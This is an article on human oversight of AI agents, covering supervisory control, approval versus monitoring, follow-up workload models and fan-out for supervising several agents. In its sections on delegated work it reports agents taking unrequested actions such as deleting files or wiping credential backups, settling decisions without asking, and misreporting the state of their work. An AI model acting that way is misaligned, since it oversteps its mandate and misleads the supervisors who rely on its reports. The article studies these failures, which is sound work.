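# Human Oversight of AI Assistants as Delegated Work Grows

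## What the human still does when an assistant does the work

Human oversight of AI assistants is the work people do to direct, check, stop or correct an AI system that carries out tasks for them. Assistants range from chatbots that draft letters to programs that rewrite large parts of a company's software. An assistant is an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps by itself between human messages. The supervisor is the person who delegates a task to an assistant and answers for the result.

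With AI agents the supervisor is usually also the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the same person has to pursue a goal of their own with the agent and, meanwhile, judge whether its steps are accurate and safe. Most of what researchers know about this double role comes from programmers, who took up agents early. In a sample of about a million tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the share of software engineering at nearly half. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models; a tool call is a single use of a tool by a model.)

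### From supervised machines to AI agents

Engineers studied this arrangement long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer does part of the steering. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, eds., 1984), produced for the US National Research Council, came out of a two-day meeting in February 1983, where nine specialists met to work out how to study such systems in general.

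The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. A person and an automated system can work the same way. In the strict sense of the term, the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer repeatedly senses and acts without waiting for instructions each time. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. For the most complex cases, they had nuclear power plants and aircraft in mind.

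The workshop found the same cycle of five activities in all of these. The supervisor plans, which includes setting subgoals; instructs the computer; monitors it and makes small adjustments; intervenes where necessary; and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other very quickly, but the supervisor applies what they learn to the next plan only after a long delay. Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds a sixth activity, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The workshop also concluded that such a system "can never be completely closed", because the human must remain able to set subgoals.

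Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human prevents unintended harm in the first, authorises consequential actions in the second, and gives responses that further train the model in the third. Someone who uses an agent today may do all three in one afternoon. Bainbridge's 1983 concern that automation erodes the skills an operator needs to step in also applies to them.

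Sheridan and Hennessy treated formal control theory as an ideal that designers could only approach. It requires equations for the process and a numerical definition of good performance. Today's AI agents take their goals in ordinary words, and their output, such as prose or code, often has no single correct version to check against. During the work, someone or something has to fill in whatever the words leave out.

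### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force and, at the end, the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model writes a message without requesting another call.

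The agent's final message may be an answer or a question. It is often the least important part of the output, since the agent's main product is the set of files it has changed along the way. A supervisor who reads "I added the file you asked for" is reading a summary written by the same model that did the work. The end of a turn also doesn't prove that the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ends when Claude judges that it has finished or that it needs more context.

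Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the points at which a person can intervene in the agent's loop. Before the work starts, the supervisor can write rules in a file that the program loads every session, choose which actions the agent may take without asking, or switch to a mode in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. During the run, the supervisor can answer permission requests, press a key to stop the agent immediately, or type a correction, which the model reads once the current tool calls finish. Afterwards, the supervisor can undo the agent's file edits, because the program saves a copy of each file before editing it.

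Each of these has limits. Rewinding restores files, but it cannot undo changes the agent made to a remote database or a live website, or recall an email sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated in its autonomy study that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible in this way, but for those, checking afterwards is too late. Restrictions that the supervisor gives only in conversation can also be lost, because the program summarizes long sessions and the summary can omit detailed early instructions. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in the file.

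### Four forms of oversight work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) draw on interviews with 17 experienced developers to sort what supervisors do into four forms.

Oversight begins with a priori control, in which the supervisor configures the agent before giving it any task, so that it has clear boundaries and is less likely to fail. The supervisor might forbid it to delete certain files, bar a code library, or describe the project in a standing instruction file. In co-planning, the supervisor and agent agree on what a particular task requires by drafting a plan, breaking the task into smaller pieces, or starting from a fragment the supervisor has written. The researchers at first considered merging these two categories, but kept them separate because configuring controls in advance differs from actively steering an agent.

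In real-time monitoring, the supervisor watches the run and intervenes when the agent leaves the plan or gets stuck. The supervisor may follow the action log, read the model's written reasoning, or pause the agent. Post hoc review happens after the run. The supervisor checks the output and how the agent reached it, then corrects the work or sends it back.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call this division a useful organising device, since they had asked people what they did before, during and after a run. It fits the older cycle of supervisory control fairly well, except that Sheridan and Hennessy had no separate step for reviewing finished work, perhaps because a power plant runs continuously and its work is never finished.

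While an agent works, a supervisor can either approve each step or watch and interrupt when something looks wrong. If approval is required, the agent sends an approval prompt before each action, such as running a command or sending a message, and waits for a reply. When the supervisor is away or distracted, work that needs approval stalls, while work that is only being watched continues even if the agent is making mistakes. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" among the ways to secure oversight, and these terms correspond roughly to approving and watching.

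As people gain experience with an assistant, they seem to shift from approving its actions to watching it work. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of oversight. The rise in interruptions supports that interpretation, but it doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect users switching off a default they disliked. That default has since changed. Anthropic says most terminal sessions in current versions start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

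### The billing case: permission, information and judgment

A hypothetical case shows what can still be missing. A developer at a company that sells subscriptions asks an agent to add refunds to the billing system. The agent reads the code that issues invoices, writes the refund function, tests it, and submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a person reviews before it becomes part of the product.

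Along with the code, the agent proposes three follow-up tasks: emailing customers when a refund goes through, building a screen where support staff can issue refunds, and correcting the monthly revenue report so that it subtracts refunds. It also returns two questions for the product's owner, who decides what the product does and on what terms. How long after paying can a customer claim a refund? Can the system change old invoices, or must it leave them unchanged and issue a separate credit note?

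During such a task, an agent may need permission, information or a judgment from a human. An agent that asks "May I run this command on the test database?" needs permission for one action, and the supervisor can answer by looking at what that action would do. An agent that asks for the password to the payment provider's test account needs information, which anyone who has it and may share it can supply. The refund period calls for a judgment about what the company wants to promise its customers and what it can afford, so the agent cannot find the answer in a file.

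A choice of this last kind is an unresolved question, one that the instructions do not settle and that depends on the supervisor's aims, knowledge or authority. Sometimes the supervisor also lacks the authority to decide. The developer is responsible for the code, but the product's owner decides the refund period, so the developer's job is to ask the owner and bring back an answer.

Anthropic's autonomy study gives a rough idea of how often each need arises. Claude classified why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude Code also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before an action (11%). These categories do not match the distinction exactly, because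 a choice between approaches may be a technical matter that any competent programmer could settle, and a vague request may lack either a fact or a decision. Still, only about a tenth of the stops were for approval, so a supervisor who thinks of oversight mainly as granting permission overlooks most of the reasons the agent stops.

Suppose the agent in the billing case never raises its two questions. The refund function needs a time limit, and the agent writes 30 days. The developer sees a prompt to edit a file and approves it. She approves the test run, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them on the same assumption, that a claim on day 30 succeeds and a claim on day 31 fails. She then approves the pull request. The company now has a 30-day refund policy that nobody chose, even though each approval was a reasonable answer to the question on the screen, which was whether the action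 was safe.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar distinction between two of their five user roles. In their example, an agent writing a research report may ask a user in the consultant role what the report should achieve and contain. With a user in the approver role, the agent has already chosen a format, a casual document in bullet points, and asks only for confirmation.

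An approver does have some power. In the example, a user who rejects the format gets others to choose from, and the product's owner could make a real decision if asked, "Customers will have 30 days to claim a refund. Is that right?" This power depends on seeing the choice, knowing that there are alternatives and having the authority to pick one. Feng and colleagues also recommend the approver role for tasks with many low-stakes decisions because it saves the user effort, and they are surely right that nobody wants to be consulted on every variable name. But a refund period looks much like any other number in the code, and they leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

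### The briefing case

The same problem can arise outside software, without any approval prompts. A manager asks an assistant for a two-page briefing on opening an office abroad, for next week's board meeting. She does not specify whether the briefing should cover only costs or also employment law and the wishes of the staff, or whether it should end in a recommendation.

The assistant reads public web pages and writes a document, and few people would want it to ask permission for either. If it considers only costs and recommends against the office, the manager receives a fluent text that looks complete, and she has no tests to run on it. The choice of scope may well have decided the recommendation, since a briefing that included the staff's wishes could have recommended the office. If the assistant had asked, the manager, unlike the developer, could probably have settled both points on her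 own authority in a minute or two. If she forwards the text unchanged, the board will assume the recommendation is hers.

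## How delegated tasks create more work for the supervisor

In the billing case, the developer delegated one task and got back six things to deal with: a pull request to review, three proposed follow-up tasks and two questions for the product's owner. If she hands the follow-up tasks to the agent, each may create more work for her. Delegating may still have been worthwhile, because writing the refund function by hand might have taken her a day, and the revenue report would have needed a correction whoever wrote the code.

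### Follow-up tasks that the assistant proposes or starts

When an agent proposes a follow-up task, the supervisor has to read and judge the proposal, but refusing it takes little work. If the agent starts the extra work without asking, she has to discover it and then decide whether to keep or undo it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take unrequested actions on harmless requests, such as deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials, or rewriting configuration that the user never mentioned. The researchers tested four agent products on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but that the rate rose to 17.1% when the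 researchers removed that statement.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use rather than constructed tests, analyzing 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The study used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly pushed back against something the agent had done, and classified 10.2% of them as actions beyond the stated scope. Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes and misread the developer's intent in 27%, so developers pushed back less often against unrequested work than against requested work done wrongly. But developers can only push back against what they notice, and they may not object to an unrequested change that looks useful.

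Some AI models also treat a question as an instruction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model continue them in the user's place. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. Overreach was low across all the scenarios, averaging about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but a supervisor doesn't know in advance which tasks will involve it.

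Agents can also keep editing when no more changes are needed. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked agents to tidy code that needed no tidying. All the models kept making changes for several turns, and agents resumed editing after reporting that they were finished. A reviewer may have to read each of those edits.

Unlike coding agents, which wait for a first request, newer personal assistants can act on what they infer the user wants. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two: Meta's Muse, which pursues ongoing goals through the user's connected applications and asks before it sends messages or buys things, and OpenAI's dots, which keep working between conversations and bring the user decisions that need human judgment. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting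 that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The assistant looks for a later departure and, if neither commitment can move, returns the conflict to the user.

Most people would rather get a message about a scheduling conflict than miss the meeting, and the assistant only pointed out a conflict that already existed. But an assistant with access to someone's calendar, mailbox and bank account could find many things worth raising, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many decisions these products send to their users.

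### Correction and repeated review

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. From the drawings and observations, the researchers described a loop of review and correction. When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer can prompt the agent again and review the new output, or fix the code by hand and check the fix. This repeats until the developer is satisfied.

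One participant explained that the first attempt often falls short because a plan cannot capture everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the developer sees those guesses only at review. When the agent settles an open question without asking, the developer may therefore have to correct the result later.

Correcting an agent can create new problems. Park and colleagues also analyzed 102 Reddit threads, where one developer described an agent that "starts building on its own previous assumptions" over a series of fixes. The researchers chose threads with a lot of material about supervision, so the threads are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

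In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, only 9.3% of episodes of agent failure ended in a resolution visible in the log, and 91.5% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the developer. The second figure is high partly because the data exclude mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained. In 22.6% of episodes the agent misreported the state of its own work, so developers have reason to check again even when the agent reports success. About nine in ten episodes took up the developer's time and effort and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

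### Questions sent back

An agent can avoid some corrections by asking first, but this takes the supervisor's time earlier in the task. Answering one question can also delay other work that is waiting for the supervisor. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the person can answer only one at a time.

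Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person answering AI agents' questions about several tasks. Each question carries a penalty for the interruption and another for the time needed to answer it, and each unfinished task adds a penalty for delay. An agent can sometimes avoid asking by searching past records, but the search takes time and may fail. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately can always give the best result, because adding a task can change which of two other questions the person should answer first.

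They also found that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, since the person can answer while the agent carries on. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses human attention. Their model omits the possibility that an agent will proceed on a guess, as agents do in practice. The company in the billing case got its 30-day refund period from such a guess.

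### Tasks that people take on because they are easy to start

Supervisors also add to their own workload. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, published in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, reports early findings from a study of a US technology company of about 200 people, conducted from April to December 2025. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

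They describe three ways work intensified. People took on tasks that others used to do or that nobody would have attempted. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering work. Work also spread into breaks, as people sent prompts over lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks. And people did more things at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI tool produced another version, or reviving long-postponed tasks because the AI could "handle them" in the background.

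The first kind created supervision work for other people. Engineers ended up coaching colleagues who were coding with AI, correcting their work and finishing their half-complete pull requests. Much of this happened in chat threads and quick conversations at someone's desk, where managers could easily miss it. Ranganathan and Ye also describe a cycle in which faster work raises expectations of speed, so people rely more on AI and take on even more work.

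In an interview with Laura Counts, also of the Haas School, Ye said that the researchers started without a fixed hypothesis and noticed the pattern as they went along. Ethnography is good at showing how a change comes about in ordinary working days. But the researchers had no comparable company without AI, so they cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of deadlines, growth or ambitious managers. Their article includes no measured hours, task counts or error rates, and it presents burnout and weaker decisions only as possible consequences. Findings from one firm whose staff adopted AI voluntarily may also not apply to a hospital or a law office.

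Other sources also suggest that delegating tasks can create more work. In a December 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people said they would usually put off. In a blog post commenting on the Berkeley article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he often works on two or three projects in parallel and feels almost drained for the day after an hour or two.

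### An illustrative model of follow-up work

A small calculation shows how these sources of work can add up. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a supervisor starts N tasks a day, and each task leads on average to m further tasks that need her attention. A further task could be a follow-up task she accepts, a correction she has to review or a question she has to answer. The first N tasks produce Nm more, those produce Nm², and so on:

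N + Nm + Nm² + Nm³ + … = N / (1 − m), for m below 1.

If m equals 1, each task creates one new task on average, so the total number of tasks grows without limit. If m is greater than 1, each round is also larger than the one before.

Take 10 tasks a day, with 20 minutes of supervision time for each task, including each further one.

| m | Tasks needing attention | Supervision time |
|---|---|---|
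| 0 | 10 | 200 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 minutes |
| 0.7 | 33 | 667 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2,000 minutes |

The supervisor's eight-hour day is full at about m = 0.58, and at m = 0.7 she needs more than eleven hours. The daily average is the same if follow-ups arrive the next morning, because each day's list then includes the previous day's follow-ups.

The most important assumption is that m stays the same from one round to the next. A fix to a fix is probably a smaller job than the original task and may lead to nothing further. If each of the 10 tasks produced 0.7 further tasks and the chain ended there, the total would be 17 tasks and 340 minutes. The calculation also assumes that she deals with every task. Real supervisors refuse tasks, leave them unfinished or check them less carefully, so if m were above 1, work would be neglected well before the supervisor's hours grew without limit.

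Nobody appears to have measured m directly. The closest available figure is 0.78 episodes of pushback per session, from dividing Tang and colleagues' 16,118 episodes by their 20,574 sessions. This ratio differs from m because a session can contain several tasks, a developer may settle an episode with one short message, and the count omits both the agent's questions and the follow-up tasks that developers were happy to accept. Measuring m would require linking every new task, question and correction to the task that caused it and recording how much human attention each one took.

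### Waiting when the day is almost full

Tasks can wait for a supervisor even when she has enough hours to handle them all. If tasks take her 20 minutes each on average, she can handle 24 in an eight-hour day. In the standard queueing model, tasks arrive randomly and independently (a Poisson process), and handling times vary randomly around their average (an exponential distribution). If she can handle μ tasks a day and λ arrive, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is 1/(μ − λ) days.

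With 20 arrivals a day, the average time is 1/(24 − 20), or a quarter of a working day. With 23, it is 1/(24 − 23), or a full working day. Three more tasks a day quadruple the average time, even though arrivals are still below her capacity of 24. At 24 or above, the backlog keeps growing. If she starts 10 tasks a day herself, a rise in m from 0.5 to about 0.565 increases arrivals from 20 to 23.

The delay comes from irregularity in when tasks arrive and how long they take. If tasks arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 20 minutes, none would wait, even at 23 a day. If arrivals were random but each task still took exactly 20 minutes, the average delay at 23 a day would fall to about half a day. Agents that deliver a batch of results overnight would increase the delay. The formula also gives a long-run average. At 23 arrivals a day, a supervisor who started with no backlog would take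 months to approach it. The formula assumes, too, that she has no other duties and never speeds up by checking less.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, describes human attention as the bottleneck. It found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), says about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for human input, while *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the 80% as a share of delays. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, but the delay matters more if it holds up a customer's refund.

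### Where the checking goes

A supervisor who stops watching every step saves time, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the work of verification moves elsewhere. Before the task, someone has to decide what the agent may touch and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system has to keep records that let a person notice a problem and step in. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair unintended effects. If a customer or colleague objects, the organization also needs evidence to review what happened.

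Checking can also become harder when it happens after the work instead of during it. A supervisor who watches each step can see the decisive action as it happens, but a short summary may omit it or reveal it only after the email has gone out. Shi and DiFranzo call this "compression". They use "substitution" for a related risk, that the agent that did the work also writes the explanation and the checks that justify it. The agent's tests in the billing case are an example.

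Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described its activity records. Only 6 made clear where a person or rule could stop an action before it took effect, 4 described an independent checker, and 2 explained how to recover from a mistake. One person classified the documents, and Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what is publicly visible because developers may have controls they haven't described.

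The audit contains no data from users, so it cannot show whether the total amount of checking stays the same when it moves. Some of it may disappear, because a supervisor can set a permission once for a hundred tasks and rerun an automated test with almost no effort. Some Reddit users quoted by Park and colleagues said that a detailed plan let them leave agents alone for long periods and reduced the rounds of correction. Hochstein connects the Anthropic study to an older principle that new automation changes the kind of work humans do. The principle comes from cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people work with complex technology, and is compatible with either a lighter or a heavier load overall.

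### Comparing human work with and without an assistant

Wu and colleagues propose a ratio that would answer the question for a given assistant. They first add up the human work that a kind of task requires with the assistant:

H = w₁F + w₂T + w₃D + w₄Q

F is how often the person intervenes, T is the time spent supervising, D is the difficulty of the decisions, and Q is the load of auditing and accountability. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each one counts. The paper then divides H by the human work that the same task takes without an assistant. A result of 0 means the assistant needs no oversight, 1 means it saves no human effort, and anything above 1 means it creates more work than it removes.

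Wu and colleagues propose the ratio but report no measurements of it. The choice of weights could determine the result. An assistant that saves hours of typing but leaves its user with many hard decisions might score well below 1 if only time counts, but above 1 if difficulty counts heavily.

If we count only time, we can combine the ratio with the follow-up calculation. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand and s minutes to supervise when delegated, and the follow-up tasks would not have arisen without the assistant. The ratio is then s / (h(1 − m)). For a two-hour task that needs 20 minutes of supervision, the ratio is one sixth with no follow-ups, one third at m = 0.5, and 1 at about m = 0.83. For a half-hour task that needs the same supervision, it reaches 1 at about m = 0.33, so delegating short tasks can easily take more time than it saves.

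Delegation can lengthen the workday even when the ratio for each task is low. Suppose someone used to write one two-hour report a day and now delegates eight, spending 20 minutes on each. The ratio for each report is one sixth, but she now spends 160 minutes a day on reports instead of 120. Whether she is worse off depends on whether anyone needed the seven extra reports. The Berkeley findings therefore don't contradict evidence that AI saves time on individual tasks.

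Estimates of time saved face the same difficulty, because they need a baseline. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the agent's successful output. The instructions excluded failed and abandoned work, as well as the work of configuring and managing agents, which would not exist without AI and so should not count as time saved. It is much harder to know whether the engineer would have done the task at all without AI.

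The Anthropic workforce study by Wilmers and colleagues found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to the Korean summary, engineers each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved code changes) as in December 2025, and there was no difference in how often agent-written and human-written code was later deleted or reverted. Over a similar period, managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of employees' work. If these figures are right, the human time behind each code change fell sharply even though supervision more than doubled as a share of work.

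The study's results call for caution because employees did not adopt the tools at random times, and commits measure volume better than value. Anthropic also sells the tools and was preparing to list its shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts a *Guardian* story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some of the saved time probably comes from leaving much of it unread.

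### What a design can change

In the follow-up calculation, total supervision time is Ns / (1 − m), where N is the number of tasks people start, s is the supervision time per task and m is the average number of further tasks each one produces. A designer can try to reduce any of the three. Halving N or s halves the total, while lowering m saves more time when m is high. With 10 tasks at 20 minutes each, lowering m from 0.7 to 0.6 saves 167 minutes a day, compared with 28 minutes for lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1.

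The best evidence for lowering m concerns unrequested changes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 requests each, and 13, 54 and 24 tasks ended with changes outside the intended scope. When the requests were repeated with a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, no tasks ended with such changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, largely because it kept trying to write to its memory files, which the permission check blocked, and left tasks incomplete.

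Those researchers had reference answers for each request, but a supervisor has to work out the scope herself, which adds to s. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent given an explicit statement of scope may match its wording instead of inferring where the task ends. The statement may therefore give her little protection against anything she forgot to mention. Some developers in Park and colleagues' threads write down which files the agent may change and what it must leave alone, but the practice seems rare. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a search of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries.

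A design can reduce the number of tasks (N) by making new ones slightly harder to start, for example by starting follow-up tasks only when the supervisor accepts them. Ranganathan and Ye recommend deliberate pauses before major decisions and batching non-urgent notifications, though they have not tested either. Batching should reduce interruptions, but it does not change the number of tasks.

Supervising each task takes less time when a supervisor can reuse earlier work. The developers in Park and colleagues' study saved recurring guidance in standing instruction files, and some in the Reddit threads had a second agent do part of the checking. Wang and colleagues propose that agents should keep searching for the answer after they ask a question, and withdraw the question if they find it.

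s and m affect each other. Five extra minutes of planning per task raise s from 20 to 25 minutes, but this saves time overall if it lowers m from 0.7 to below 0.625. A supervisor who halves her time per task to 10 minutes saves nothing if the mistakes she overlooks raise m from 0.5 to 0.75. The calculation also leaves out silent defects, which are errors that pass every check and give no visible sign of failure. Nobody knows these errors exist, so they add nothing to her list.

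## Supervising several assistants at the same time

When an agent works alone for 20 minutes, many developers use the time to start a second agent on another task. Roboticists studied the limits of this arrangement in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to direct several search-and-rescue robots. They called the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once "fan-out."

### Neglect time and interaction time

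A robot's performance tends to decline once its user stops paying attention to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the robot then needs the person. Their formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

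While the person deals with one robot, the others run alone, and the 1 stands for the robot that has the person's attention.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a different version, activity time / interaction time. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives a new command, so it includes any minutes in which the robot works while the person is still dealing with it. If O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active, then activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time. Dividing by interaction time gives:

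fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + O

A car moves the whole time the driver steers it, so O is 1 and the two versions agree. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0. Olsen and Wood's version then gives a result that is lower by one, because it counts only the robots working at an average moment and leaves out the robot being set up.

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots in a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and 10 targets to find. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.46 moving. With robots that planned a way around nearby obstacles, they averaged 5.11, or 9.09 when the maze had fewer obstacles. On a lower-resolution screen that made people scroll, the average fell from 5.11 to 3.97. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, the task and the interface as well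 as the person.

### The calculation for coding agents

Suppose a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a developer's attention. Coding agents usually pause while they wait for a reply, so each cycle lasts 25 minutes and takes up a fifth of her time. She can therefore supervise five agents, with four running on average while she deals with the fifth.

| Case | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention | Fan-out |
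|---|---|---|---|
| The developer resumes each task instantly | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| She needs 3 more minutes to recover the context | 20 | 8 | 3.5 |
| The agent also stops with a question halfway through | 10 | 8 | 2.25 |

The last row assumes that the question takes as much attention as the finished work. A question she can answer in one minute takes less time, but she still needs three minutes to remember what the agent was doing. Each 20-minute run then takes 12 minutes of her time, and the fan-out is about 2.7.

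Those three minutes go to context switching, which means recalling the goals and problems of one task after working on another. It is one of the four parts of interaction time that Olsen and Wood list. The others are choosing which robot to attend to, solving its problem and entering the command. Olsen and Wood expected context switching and choosing a robot to take longer as the number of robots grew. In a test with robots that could bounce off obstacles, slowing the robots raised the fan-out from 1.6 to 4.4, and the estimated effort per interaction rose by about 40%. If the same is true of coding agents, a developer who adds a fourth agent also spends slightly longer on each interaction with the other three.

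In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the programmer Osmani reaches the same limit from Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If a share s of a job has to be done one step at a time, extra processors can speed up the job by a factor of at most 1/s. For Osmani, human judgment is the part that has to be done one step at a time. In the first row of the table, s is 5 minutes out of 25, or 1/5, so the limit is again 5.

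A developer who runs agents at this limit is busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% ceiling on busy time would lower the table's 5 agents to 3.5, and its 3.5 to about 2.5.

### When agents wait for the human

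The formula also assumes that agents never need the developer at the same time, but in practice two may stop while the developer is busy with a third. A standard queueing model, in which one mechanic repairs several machines, gives a rough estimate of the time lost. Suppose five agents each run for 20 minutes on average and then need 5 minutes of attention on average, with both times varying randomly. On average, 3.2 agents are running, compared with 4 if none had to wait, and one is waiting for the developer. Together the five finish 9.6 runs an hour. A sixth agent would raise that to 10.6, while a single agent with the developer to itself finishes 2.4.

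Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They distinguish three reasons why an uncrewed aircraft waits: the operator is working out what to do with it, which they count as interaction time, is busy with another aircraft, or has not noticed that it needs anything.

To measure these, they had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. Failing to notice caused the longest delays, averaging about 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out under a heavy workload by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software,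 so the exact percentages are unreliable.

One version highlighted busy periods in the coming schedule and suggested changes. It was meant to reduce the operators' workload, but they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft, which then waited longer.

The revised formula is probably too strict for coding agents. If each of the developer's agents sits unnoticed for five minutes after stopping, the formula gives 20 / (5 + 5) + 1, or 3 agents. But that wait takes none of her time, and a stopped coding agent is merely idle, whereas a waiting aircraft may fly into enemy fire. She could therefore run more than three agents and accept that each would be idle for part of the day. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* likewise concludes that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the usual fan-out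 estimate. For agents that can safely stop, fan-out seems to mark the point where another agent adds little.

### How long the supervisor thinks the agent can run

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a human by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. People actually left robots alone for far less time. They saw a dead end coming and stepped in early, or set only nearby goals because they didn't trust the robot to get around obstacles.

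*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised model that accounts for this by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long a human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement on a different task.

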